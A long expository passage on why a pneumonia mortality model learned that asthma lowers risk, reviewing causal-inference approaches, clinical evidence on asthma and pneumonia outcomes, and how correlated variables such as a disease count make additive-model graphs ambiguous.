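Lasko and colleagues are a little hard on the 2015 paper. Caruana and colleagues write that asthma patients have a much higher risk "if not hospitalized", and they warn readers not to interpret the graphs causally. Lasko and colleagues also repeat the intensive-care explanation as fact, although the pneumonia records cannot confirm it. Stating the assumption in 1995 and 1997 did not identify the patients for whom it was likely to fail, but the asthma rule did point to one such group, and for this reason Lasko and colleagues credit the 2015 work with showing the value of interpretable models.

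### Adding a variable for treatment

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest giving the model the missing information about care by adding a variable for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expect that a retrained model would then associate asthma by itself with a higher risk of death, but they did not test this on data.

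The suggestion is practical because a doctor can find out about a past visit before deciding whether to admit the patient. But it works only if the specialist's care explains the asthma patients' low death rate. If the cause is intensive care after admission, and asthma patients get it whether or not they have seen a specialist, the asthma term will probably stay negative.

Adding a variable for intensive care would be closer to the usual explanation. In the worked example, it restores the expected direction, with asthma patients dying more often than others both on the ward (20% against 12.8%) and in intensive care (7.5% against 4.8%). But "no" for intensive care in this dataset means care on a hospital ward, so a doctor who entered "no" to estimate an asthma patient's risk under home care would get 20% when that risk is 25%.

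The direction came out right only because the example has no hidden differences in how ill the patients are. Suppose instead that doctors routinely send asthma patients to intensive care, but send other patients only when they look gravely ill in ways that aren't recorded. The 10% of non-asthma patients who go there have a home-care risk of 52%, and the other 90% have a risk of 12%, so the average is still 16%. Intensive care cuts the risk for the first group to 15.6%, and ward care cuts it for the second to 9.6%. A comparison of these death rates would make intensive care look harmful. Among intensive care patients, asthma would again look protective, with a death rate of 7.5% for patients with asthma and 15.6% for those without.

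Van Geloven and colleagues found this kind of reversal in a model of heart disease and stroke built on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicted an 11% risk over five years. When they changed only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. This is probably because people take the medication for earlier high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model does not include. The result therefore does not show that stopping the medication would lower her risk.

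Such a reading is valid only if the other variables in the model form a valid adjustment set. They must account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and none of them may be a consequence of the treatment. The way patients entered the data must also not create a false association. Researchers usually pick variables because they improve prediction, and such variables will not in general meet these conditions. In the pneumonia file, for example, some recorded values may already reflect treatment.

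Training only on patients who got one kind of treatment is another way of holding treatment fixed, so it has the same weaknesses, but it is common. Van Geloven's group cite a review of 58 studies that predict outcomes for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used only patients already on the machine, yet 11 said their main purpose was to help decide whether to start the treatment. Similarly, the pneumonia models use only data from hospital patients but are meant to help decide who should be admitted.

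### Predicting the outcome of a chosen treatment

A more direct approach is to define the risk of interest first, then look for data and methods that can estimate it. Schulam and Saria (2017) open *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* with the asthma case and argue that it reflects a general limitation of ordinary predictive models, whose predictions include the effects of whatever treatment policy was in place when the data were collected.

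Their alternative uses potential outcomes. For each possible action *a*, a patient has an outcome *Y*[*a*] that would follow if doctors took that action. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, and the rest are counterfactual. Home-care risk is the probability that *Y*[home] is death, given the patient's findings. The records show something else, the outcomes of patients who actually got each treatment. Two assumptions make the observed and counterfactual probabilities equal:

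$$P(Y[a] \mid X) = P(Y \mid A = a, X)$$

*Consistency* means that the outcome of a patient who got treatment *a* is *Y*[*a*]. This requires the treatment to be reasonably well defined. "Home" could mean antibiotics and an attentive family, or an empty flat with no follow-up. Cooper and colleagues say doctors should consider the home environment alongside the model's prediction.

*No unmeasured confounders* means that, among patients with the same recorded findings, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under each option. The assumption fails if a doctor admits someone because they look sicker than their test results suggest, and nobody records that impression.

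Schulam and Saria developed their method for measurements taken over time, such as a patient's declining lung capacity under a series of treatments. It models when and why doctors act, as well as how patients respond, to remove the effect of the old treatment policy from the predictions. They need a version of the confounding assumption that holds at every moment, and they also assume that the timing of measurements gives no extra information about their values. They acknowledge that statistical tests cannot confirm these assumptions.

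*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) applies the counterfactual approach to evaluating risk scores and judging their fairness. A model that correctly predicts a 25% risk of death for asthma patients treated at home would look badly wrong on hospital records where 10% of asthma patients died. Any test against home-care risk has to rely on patients who stayed at home, and on the same assumptions used in training about why they did.

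Treatment can also begin after the prediction. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) propose that researchers state which question about later treatment a model is meant to answer. They call the quantity that matches the question a "predictimand". The paper formally defines several predictimands, gives the assumptions needed to estimate each, and compares them on data from patients with end-stage kidney disease. For pneumonia, "risk if the patient goes home and stays there" differs from "risk if the patient goes home but can come into hospital after getting worse". The second is probably closer to what a doctor has in mind, and it depends on how quickly the patient could return.

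QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide whom to offer statins, illustrates the problem that van Geloven and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper. It predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, but its developers ignored statin treatment that began during those years. Someone may get a low prediction because similar people later started taking statins. If doctors then withhold statins because of the prediction, they change the practice it depended on.

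To avoid this, the 2024 paper recommends "predictions under interventions", meaning a separate risk for each option the doctor is considering. For pneumonia, these would be the risks at home, on a ward and in intensive care. Researchers would need to record when treatments start and stop, along with the variables that influence those choices, many of which change over time. They would still have to assume that they had recorded enough of these variables. Van Geloven's group stress that more data and more flexible algorithms cannot remove these problems, because they come from how patients got their treatment.

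### Why inpatient records are not enough

The MediQual file fails an even more basic requirement because it contains nobody whose treatment was "home". When *a* is set to home, the right-hand side of the equation above is the death rate in an empty group. The file would provide no data for estimating that rate even if consistency held and it recorded every confounder.

The worked example makes this concrete. Its hospital records show death rates on the ward of 20% with asthma and 12.8% without. What these rates imply about home care depends entirely on how much good the ward does:

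| Assumed effect of ward care on risk | Home-care risk with asthma | Home-care risk without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 0.5 | 40% | 25.6% |
| Multiplies it by 0.8 | 25% | 16% |
| No effect | 20% | 12.8% |
| Multiplies it by 1.25 | 16% | 10.2% |

All four rows are compatible with the same hospital records. The last row would apply if hospital infections did more harm than ward care did good. The table also assumes that the ward helps both groups equally, which the records cannot show either. If ward care did more for one group, the gap between the two home-care risks could be wider or narrower than in any row. Data from more inpatients would make the 20% and 12.8% estimates more precise but would not help to choose among the rows.

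Admission decisions can distort the comparison between inpatients with and without asthma. If doctors admit asthma patients with mild pneumonia as a precaution but admit others only when they are seriously ill, the asthma patients in hospital will be less ill on average. They could then die less often even if their treatment were no better. Adjusting for the recorded findings would correct for this only as far as those findings capture how ill each patient was.

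Adding data on outpatients would fill the empty group but would not remove the confounding. Doctors send home patients who seem well enough, so outpatients with asthma are probably the milder cases. Their death rate would therefore understate the risk of sending home an asthma patient whom a doctor would normally admit. If doctors admit nearly everyone with asthma, the data will also include very few of these outpatients.

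Randomized trials avoid the confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. Ordinary predictive methods can then estimate the risk under each option, but van Geloven's group note that trials tend to be small and to have strict entry rules. Cooper and colleagues' ethical objection applies most strongly to very ill patients. It would be weaker for a trial limited to patients whom doctors considered safe either at home or in the hospital, but that trial could not estimate home-care risks for anyone else and might well exclude people with asthma.

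Researchers can also test the decision aid without knowing anyone's home-care risk. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the aid. The result would favour the aid if patients whose clinicians had it stayed at home more often and died or became seriously ill no more often than the other patients. Van Geloven's group recommend a similar trial in which whole hospitals are assigned to use a model or go without. Such a trial would measure the consequences of using the model, including any cases in which doctors overruled it. But if asthma patients were a small share of those enrolled, the average could hide harm to them unless the researchers reported the asthma patients' results separately.

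## Clinical evidence on why asthma patients died less often

The usual explanation is that asthma patients with pneumonia died less often because they got better care than others. The MediQual file records no treatments, so testing this explanation requires data on other patients. The reason matters for triage, because if asthma patients survive by seeing a doctor early or because they already use steroid inhalers, they would keep much of the benefit even if they were sent home.

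### Asthma and death from pneumonia

The asthma effect in the American records is moderate. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) refits additive models to these records and finds that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death than otherwise similar patients (odds ratio 0.80). The odds were 18% lower for patients with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. The paper reports that these estimates did not depend on the type of model.

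The gap was much larger in Swiss hospital records. In *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (2014), Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues used a database of all hospital stays in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. They paired 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matching them on age, sex and month of admission. The in-hospital death rate was 1.4% for the asthma patients and 4.8% for the others, which works out to an odds ratio of about 0.28. In the 17,075 pairs for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the death rate was 5.8% for patients with COPD and 6.7% for those without, an odds ratio of about 0.86.

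The Swiss researchers could not adjust for how ill the patients were, and their database did not record intensive care, ventilation or steroid use. They argue that the asthma patients had more chronic disease than their matches, because they averaged 1.7 on the Charlson index, a weighted count of chronic conditions, while their matches averaged 0.7. But the index usually gives one point for chronic lung disease, including asthma, so asthma itself could account for the whole difference.

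*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014), a study with better clinical detail, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients in Spain over 12 years. The 139 with asthma were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia on arrival, yet their mortality was similar to that of the others. This is weak evidence against the American result, because 139 patients are too few to reliably show a small difference in mortality. At a death rate of 10%, an odds ratio of 0.80 would mean about 11 deaths among them instead of 14.

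### Influenza and Covid-19

Influenza studies found a pattern like the Swiss one. *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,520 patients from 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Of those with asthma, 11.2% needed intensive care or died, compared with 19.8% of the others. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.72). *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* (Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues, 2013) analysed 473 patients in the United States, 29% of whom had asthma. Those with asthma died less often, and 13% of them needed a ventilator, compared with 23% of the rest. These figures are also unadjusted, and 39% of the asthma patients were aged 2 to 17.

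Most pooled results for Covid-19 also suggest a lower risk of death with asthma. *The Risk of COVID-19 Related Hospitalsation, Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality* combined estimates adjusted for at least one other disease and found an odds ratio for death of 0.83 with asthma (0.71 to 0.96). *Association of Preexisting Asthma and Other Allergic Diseases With Mortality* pooled 13 adjusted estimates and found 0.85, with an interval that includes no difference (0.67 to 1.07). The eight unadjusted estimates in the same review gave 1.22 (0.91 to 1.65). Among hospital patients only, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* found 0.87 (0.68 to 1.10) across seven studies with 10,136 patients, while the Spanish studies in *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* gave 0.73 (0.68 to 0.79).

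These numbers are close to the 0.80 from the pneumonia records, but Covid-19 is an imperfect substitute for 1980s pneumonia. In the first of these reviews, patients with COPD had 1.28 times the odds of death from Covid-19 of other patients, whereas chronic lung disease was associated with lower odds in the American data. The severity of asthma also matters. Bloom, Drake and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of adverse outcomes in patients with underlying respiratory conditions*, studied 75,463 British hospital patients with Covid-19. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2021), those with severe asthma had 1.2 times the adjusted odds of death of patients without asthma.

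### Whether asthma patients got more intensive care

Few studies compare the care that patients with and without asthma received. Of these, *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) covers the period closest to the American records. It examines residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who fell ill between 1964 and 1983 from pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. Patients with asthma did not differ significantly from the others in how often they went to intensive care or how long they stayed, but there were only 11 of them, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

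Later evidence does not show a clear excess of intensive care either. Terraneo and colleagues found similar rates of mechanical ventilation in the two groups. The British influenza study counted intensive care as a bad outcome, so routinely sending asthma patients there would have made their results look worse, but their results were better. For Covid-19, two pooled, adjusted odds ratios for admission to intensive care with asthma were 0.75 (0.55 to 1.02) and 1.14 (0.79 to 1.65).

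None of this refutes the explanation, because admission to intensive care depends on both how ill patients are and how cautious their doctors are. If asthma patients were less ill but doctors sent them to intensive care more readily, the two effects could cancel out. What doctors did in Britain in 2009 or during Covid-19 is also weak evidence about American practice in 1987.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared patients with and without asthma who were all in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment, patients with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of patients without asthma (0.44 to 0.97). More frequent use of intensive care cannot directly explain this difference, since all the patients were already there, but it could have an indirect effect if doctors sent asthma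 patients at an earlier stage of illness.

The sepsis study also separated stable asthma from an acute attack. Patients having an attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, though the estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 1.35 to 11.97. The pneumonia dataset has a single asthma variable, so a model has one term for both patients with long-controlled asthma and those struggling to breathe because of it.

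### Who reaches the hospital

The model adjusts for age, so the fact that asthma patients were younger cannot explain its asthma term. A tendency to admit asthma patients with milder infections could explain it, and Terraneo's patients fit this explanation. Those with asthma arrived with lower scores on two standard severity scales, the PSI and CURB-65, and with better blood oxygen for the amount of oxygen they were breathing. Both scales add points for age, so a younger group would be expected to score somewhat lower, but the oxygen measure does not include age.

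Covid-19 data show how admission can hide a danger. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* reviews an analysis of 35 million adults, in and out of hospital, that compared people with and without asthma. These are its adjusted hazard ratios, which compare rates of an event over time, for people on the two higher doses of inhaled steroids:

| Inhaled steroid dose | Hospital admission | Death | Death ratio divided by admission ratio |
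|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.53 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| High | 1.52 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Asthma patients on these doses were more likely to die of Covid-19 than other adults. But their risk of admission was raised by more than their risk of death, so they would appear to be at lower risk in a dataset of hospital patients. The division in the last column is approximate because some people die without reaching a hospital, and it can't distinguish the admission of milder cases from better outcomes in hospital. Still, it shows that an odds ratio near 0.80 among inpatients is compatible with a higher risk of death in the whole population.

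Evidence from influenza patients counts against the explanation that hospitals had a lower admission threshold for people with asthma. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* reports that Myles and colleagues rejected this explanation because equal proportions of patients with and without asthma had pneumonia on arrival. Asthma patients were also more likely to have severe breathing difficulty, but this is not conclusive because the difficulty may come from the asthma rather than from a worse infection.

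### Early treatment and steroids

Dusemund and colleagues, like Caruana in his later talks, suggest that asthma patients seek help sooner, and add that family doctors may be more cautious with them. Terraneo's data provide some direct support, as 32% of asthma patients had already taken antibiotics, compared with 24% of the others.

Dusemund's group tested this idea with heart failure patients, who also see specialists and have reason to take breathlessness seriously, so early attention should help them too. Yet 12.5% of 7,084 heart failure patients with pneumonia died, compared with 9.4% of their matches, and the researchers concluded that early attention was unlikely to explain the lower death rate among asthma patients. The test is weak because the danger of heart failure itself could outweigh any benefit of prompt care. The researchers also acknowledge that doctors may at first blame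 the heart for symptoms of pneumonia.

Inhaled steroids, a standard asthma treatment, might also protect patients by reducing inflammation in the lungs. The evidence is inconsistent:

- In Terraneo's study, 53% of asthma patients used them, against 17% of the others, but long-term use made no difference to outcomes among those with asthma.
- In Bloom's Covid-19 study, use within two weeks before admission went with 14% lower mortality in asthma patients aged 50 and over, but brought no benefit in chronic lung disease. Bloom and colleagues note that OpenSAFELY, another large British study, reached a different result.
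- In *Association between pre-existing respiratory disease and its treatment, and severe COVID-19*, a study of a whole population, regular users had a slightly higher adjusted risk of death, with a hazard ratio of 1.15 (1.01 to 1.31).
- In the British influenza study, people who took inhaled steroids for conditions other than asthma got no protection, according to MDedge's *Asthma Blunted Worst H1N1 Outcomes*.

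If steroids help only people with asthma, something about asthma itself may contribute to their lower death rate. *Patterns of systemic and local inflammation in patients with asthma* found lower blood levels of several inflammatory proteins in asthma patients hospitalized with influenza than in other influenza patients. None of these studies establishes why asthma patients with pneumonia died less often in the late 1980s, but they make it hard to treat hospital care as the only possible explanation.

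### Missing asthma histories

Gaps in the records could also make asthma look protective. Patients who die tend to have fewer of their chronic conditions coded than patients who survive, perhaps because staff concentrate on the emergency. When a dying patient's asthma goes unrecorded, the death is counted among patients without asthma.

Even if asthma had no effect on death, a small gap in recording it would be enough to produce the odds ratio of 0.80 found in the American records. If hospitals recorded asthma for every survivor who had it but for only four in five of those who died with it, the odds of death among patients with recorded asthma would fall by a fifth. To produce the Swiss ratio of 0.28 this way, hospitals would have had to miss asthma in about seven of every ten patients who died with it, which is much less plausible.

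The American file may have fewer such gaps than the Swiss one, because MediQual's staff read the charts, while the Swiss researchers relied on diagnosis codes. The staff would still have missed any asthma history that was not recorded in the charts. *Using severity measures to predict the likelihood of death for pneumonia inpatients* (Iezzoni, Shwartz and colleagues, 1996) compared chart data with discharge codes for 18,016 patients. Three methods based on discharge codes each ranked more than a quarter of the patients very differently from MediQual's chart-based severity score, which agreed better with clinical signs of danger.

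Heart attacks offer a rough comparison, since missing medical histories should make asthma look protective there too. *Presentation, management and mortality after a first MI* found that asthma had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.98 for death in hospital among British patients with the more severe type of heart attack. The confidence interval, 0.59 to 1.62, is too wide to exclude an effect as large as the one seen in pneumonia.

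### The chest-pain variable

Chest pain has the largest effect of the three conditions, and its name has misled readers. Caruana and colleagues call the variable "history of chest pain", and Lengerich and colleagues class it as a chronic comorbidity, which suggests something like heart disease. In the 1997 list of variables, Cooper and colleagues have pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that comes from the inflamed lining of the lungs. In someone with pneumonia, this is usually a symptom of the pneumonia itself. The list puts it under patient history, which probably explains the later name, but leaves it out of the count of ten chronic diseases. (One of the 1997 tables words the entry loosely enough that it might include other chest pain.)

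Medical researchers already knew that pneumonia patients with pleuritic pain die less often. *Prognosis and outcomes of patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1996) combined 127 groups with 33,148 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) for pleuritic pain. That figure is unadjusted, so it is consistent with a reduction of a little over 30% once a model accounts for age and other findings. Asthma is not among the eleven factors that the review linked to mortality.

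Chest pain could be associated with survival for several ordinary reasons. Sharp pain may bring people to a doctor sooner, and it may be more common in younger patients. Confused or comatose patients cannot report pain, so they would appear in the data as having none. Chest pain may also be more common in less dangerous pneumonia, in which case its link with survival would not depend on better care. A low risk score for chest pain therefore adds little support to the idea that treatment explains why asthma patients died less often.

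### Finding the marks of treatment in risk curves

Lengerich and colleagues look for treatment effects in the shape of a model's curves. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, which can cause a jump or a reversal in the death rate at that point. Two scoring systems for intensive care, for example, have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

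The team simulated eight cases, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with either strict or loose use of a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the risk of death without treatment is 5% for each unit of some blood marker, so 10% at a level of 2 and 20% at a level of 4, while the risk with treatment is 12% at any level. Treatment then helps everyone above 2.4. If doctors treat only patients who have reached 4, the death rate climbs to almost 20% just below that level and drops to 12% at it, and patients between 2.4 and 4 run a risk they could have avoided. If doctors instead treat a steadily growing share of patients, from none at a level of 2 to all at 6, the death rate rises and then falls gradually, from 10% at 2 to 16% at 4 and 12% at 6, so patients with the highest levels look safer than those in the middle.

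To find jumps automatically, the researchers examine each small step in a curve *f*. They replace the part around the step with a straight line between its neighbours, which gives a smoother curve $\tilde f$. They then compare how well the two versions fit the patients' actual outcomes *Y*, given their findings *X*:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

A large positive *T* means the outcomes fit a jump better than a gradual change. For reversals, the researchers record only whether each part of the curve rises or falls, and use a standard statistical method to find where the direction changes. They keep the places where risk rises and then falls, because a dip in the middle of a curve usually marks the healthy range. Repeated refitting, as in the 2015 model, shows how stable each result is.

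In the pneumonia records, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 and declined when creatinine rose above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney trouble. To see whether treatment could be responsible, the team used MIMIC, a set of intensive care records from a Boston hospital that includes treatments. In its newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 and lower above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Risk also fell when sodium rose above 150 mEq/L, as doctors gave more water and electrolytes.

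This is better evidence of a treatment effect than anything available for asthma, but it still only compares two curves. Dialysis use rises at a creatinine level of 3, where risk is highest, and again at 6, where risk is lower. People on long-term dialysis can also have very high creatinine without a new crisis, which might be another reason the death rate is lower at the top of the scale. Lengerich and colleagues write that prospective studies are needed to establish cause, and that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data.

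The tests cannot detect anything in a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, because its curve has only two points, "no" and "yes". A straight line through those points gives every patient the same prediction as a step does, so *T* is zero however large the asthma effect is. A reversal needs a rise followed by a fall, which takes at least three points. Lengerich and colleagues call the asthma effect "counter-causal" because it contradicts medical knowledge. The cause cannot be inferred from the curve's shape, since intensive care, milder admissions and missing histories would all produce the same drop from "no" to "yes".

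## Correlated predictors, fitting choices and attempts to repair the model

The drop from "no" to "yes" in the asthma graph also depends on which other variables the model contains and how the fitting procedure divides an effect among them. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing variables and retraining the model would change some of the remaining graphs. At least three inputs overlap with asthma. Chronic lung disease is a related diagnosis, wheezing is a common symptom of asthma, and the "number of diseases" variable includes asthma in its total. The disease count is the most serious problem because it can leave even the sign of the asthma term undetermined.

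### The disease count

Cooper and colleagues' table of variables lists ten conditions: chronic lung disease, asthma, diabetes, congestive heart failure, ischemic heart disease, cerebrovascular disease, chronic liver disease, chronic renal failure, seizures and cancer. These are followed by the "number of above disease conditions", a whole number from 0 to 10. The 2015 model uses all ten conditions and the count as separate inputs. The following inference from the published list appears in neither paper.

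Suppose the count is exact. Let $D_k$ be 1 if a patient has condition *k* and 0 if not, so that the count *N* is the sum of the ten $D_k$. Let $b_k$ be the amount that condition *k* adds to the risk score, and let $h(N)$ be the curve for the count. Now pick any number *c*, add it to all ten disease terms, and subtract *c* times *N* from the curve:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} (b_k + c)\,D_k + h(N) - cN = \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k D_k + h(N)$$

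The two changes cancel because *c* times the sum of the $D_k$ is *cN*. Every patient keeps the same prediction, so the two versions fit any set of records equally well. The asthma term alone could therefore have any size and either sign.

Here are two invented models that differ only in this way, with *c* = 0.30:

| Contribution to the risk score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma term | −0.20 | +0.10 |
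| Cancer term | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| Count, for each condition | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Total change from adding asthma to a record | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total change from adding cancer to a record | +0.70 | +0.70 |

Models A and B give every patient the same prediction, but a doctor reading the asthma graph would think asthma is protective in Model A and dangerous in Model B. For example, a patient with both asthma and cancer gets +0.60 from these terms in either model.

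The data do determine the combined change from adding asthma to a patient's record. For a patient with *n* of the other conditions, it is

$$b_{\text{asthma}} + h(n+1) - h(n)$$

The data also determine the difference between any two disease terms. Asthma is 0.80 below cancer in both models, so the data can show that asthma is the less dangerous of the two. The asthma graph alone describes a comparison that no pair of patients could provide, because two patients with the same count and the same entries for the other nine conditions must also have the same entry for asthma.

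Centring the terms does not solve this problem, although Caruana and colleagues say it makes the model identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one version of it. The shift above is still possible after centring, because the centred changes to the ten disease terms and the count term still cancel for every patient.

How much this matters for the published asthma graph depends on the curve for the number of listed diseases. In the 2015 model, having no listed disease lowers the risk score, and the score rises slowly as the count goes from one to three. The curve is then flat or falling until the count passes six, where it climbs steeply with wide error bars. For a patient whose only listed disease is asthma, the step from zero to one therefore offsets at least part of the negative asthma term. The paper doesn't give the sum of the two. The odds ratio of 0.80 that Lengerich's group later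 found in the same records is ambiguous in the same way if their models included the count.

The doubt is about how to read the number on the graph, and it is not a reason to think the asthma pattern is an artifact. The pattern reportedly also appeared in the Pittsburgh rule learner, which used a different method, and the matched Swiss patients had a lower death rate in a comparison that used no disease count.

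Anyone with the file could test whether the count is exact by adding up the ten condition columns. If it is, replacing the count with the number of conditions *other than* asthma would make the asthma term reflect the whole change from adding asthma. The other nine terms would still be ambiguous. The chest pain term doesn't have this problem in either case, because chest pain is not one of the ten conditions.

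### When variables overlap without matching exactly

The general name for the problem is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, call it perfect when some set of functions, one of each variable and not all zero, adds up with a constant to zero for every case in the data. Adding this combination to a fitted model doesn't change its predictions. An exact disease count meets the definition because the functions $D_k$ for each condition and −*N* for the count add up to zero.

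Wheezing and asthma overlap more loosely. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes a similar case in housing data, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two terms well but not each term separately. Adding a function to one term and subtracting the best available prediction of that function from the other hardly changes the model's output wherever the two variables move together. More patients with only wheezing or only asthma would help to separate those two terms, whereas no number of patients can separate an exact count from its parts.

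The choice of variables can matter as much as the curves. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depended directly on three variables, one of which was nearly a function of a fourth. They fitted one additive neural model to the correct three variables and another in which the fourth replaced the one it nearly determined. The average prediction errors were 0.528 and 0.539, and the simulated noise was 0.5. The errors alone give little reason to prefer the correct model, although the two models would lead to different explanations of the outcome.

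Siems and colleagues propose a penalty during training that discourages terms from rising and falling together. They tested it on an outcome that depended only on the first of two variables. The penalized model usually picked the right variable when the correlation between the two was 0.9, but picked either when they were identical. Zhang and colleagues object that such a choice is arbitrary and show that the penalized terms can still depend on each other in ways that correlation does not measure. They think the best current option is to give experts several equally accurate models and leave the choice of variables to them.

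For the pneumonia model, this would mean showing doctors versions like Model A and Model B side by side. The error bars on the 2015 graphs show how much the graphs vary between samples of patients, so they can't replace this comparison. Because the same procedure divides overlapping effects in much the same way each time, the bars could be narrow even if another division, with the opposite sign for asthma, would predict equally well.

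### Different algorithms, different graphs

The data don't settle this choice, so it depends on the fitting algorithm. Chang and colleagues compared additive models fitted by different algorithms on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. On those records, the method behind the 2015 graphs, which cycles through the variables in turn, had an AUC of 0.853, as did a method that penalizes jumps between neighbouring values. Splines scored 0.852. A greedy version of the cycling method, which always works on the most useful variable next, scored 0.847. The scores varied by 0.006 to 0.009 across five repeats, so these differences are too small to justify choosing one model over another.

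The models differed more than their scores did. To measure how widely each model spreads its predictions over the variables, Chang's group reduced it to its baseline and restored the terms one at a time, most useful first. The measure is near 0 if the error falls almost at once, because a few variables account for most of the drop, and near 50 if the variables contribute evenly. On the pneumonia data, it was 29.7 for the rotating method, 20.6 for the greedy version and 19.5 for splines.

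The team also tested whether the algorithms could recover known curves. They kept the real patients' variables but generated artificial outcomes from five kinds of additive model, then measured how far each algorithm's curves were from the true ones. They scaled the results from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, and reported each algorithm's lowest score. For pneumonia, the jump-penalizing method scored 64.4, the rotating method 40.0, splines 3.6 and the greedy version 0. Splines and the rotating method had almost the same AUC on the real outcomes, so a high AUC is weak evidence that a graph is right.

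Models that rely on few variables can hide a pattern completely. In records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, the greedy model showed almost no effect of race on predicted reoffending, while a spline model of similar accuracy showed a strong one. The greedy model may have picked up the same information through other variables. Its prediction error was 0.5% higher than the rotating model's overall, but 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. In census data on income, the gap was 5.3% overall and 19.1% for 271 people in the racial category "Other". These groups are small, and among 11 Native American defendants the greedy model did slightly better, so the percentages are not very reliable. Still, an algorithm can neglect a variable that matters only to a small group and lose little accuracy overall.

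Chang's group do not discuss how the asthma term changed from one algorithm to another. Smoothness would matter little, because asthma has only two values, but how an algorithm shares effects among overlapping variables could matter a great deal. A sparse model might give asthma a flat graph and still lower asthma patients' predicted risk through wheezing, chronic lung disease and the count. A doctor looking at the asthma graph would then find nothing wrong.

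### Three repairs and what they leave behind

The most obvious repair is to delete the asthma variable and retrain. With an exact count, this may change nothing. A model that knows the count and the other nine conditions also knows whether the patient has asthma:

$$D_{\text{asthma}} = N - \sum_{k \neq \text{asthma}} D_k$$

If the count is two and only one of the other nine entries is "yes", the second condition must be asthma. A retrained version of Model A could add 0.20 to the other nine disease terms and subtract 0.20 per condition from the count. It would have no asthma graph, but adding asthma to a record would still lower the risk score by 0.10. In practice, a model built from small trees would probably recover only part of the effect, because it would have to adjust ten terms together and fitting stops early.

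Deleting both asthma and the count would close this route, but some of the effect would move to chronic lung disease and wheezing. Suppose the asthma term was −0.20, half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, and almost no other patients do. A retrained model would then lower the wheezing term by about 0.10. Asthma patients who wheeze would keep half of their reduction, and patients who wheeze for other reasons would get a new one, so the repair would spread the problem to them.

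Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this, because every other graph stays as it was. But the result of zeroing the term, or of redrawing it as positive, depends on how the original fit happened to divide the effect between asthma and the count:

| Repair | Change from adding asthma, Model A | Change from adding asthma, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Delete the variable and retrain, with full recovery | −0.10 | −0.10 |
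| Set the asthma term to zero | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Redraw the asthma term at +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

The two models made identical predictions before the repair. Zeroing the term makes asthma raise the predicted risk in Model A but lowers asthma patients' predicted risk further in Model B. An expert who wants asthma to raise the score by a certain amount should therefore set the combined change, not the height of one graph.

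Neither edit changes the other overlapping terms. An asthma patient whose chart also records chronic lung disease still gets the reduction in predicted risk for that condition, and any effect the model has learned for wheezing also remains.

Retraining without any asthma patients, one of the fixes the Pittsburgh researchers could have used for their neural networks, has a related weakness. The model would learn nothing about asthma directly, but asthma would still add one to a new patient's count of conditions. The slope of that count is as arbitrary as before among the remaining nine conditions, so the prediction for a new patient with asthma would be partly arbitrary too.

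An expert redrawing the term would also have to get a value for it from outpatient data or clinical judgement, because the inpatient records can't provide one.

### Editing the pneumonia model by hand

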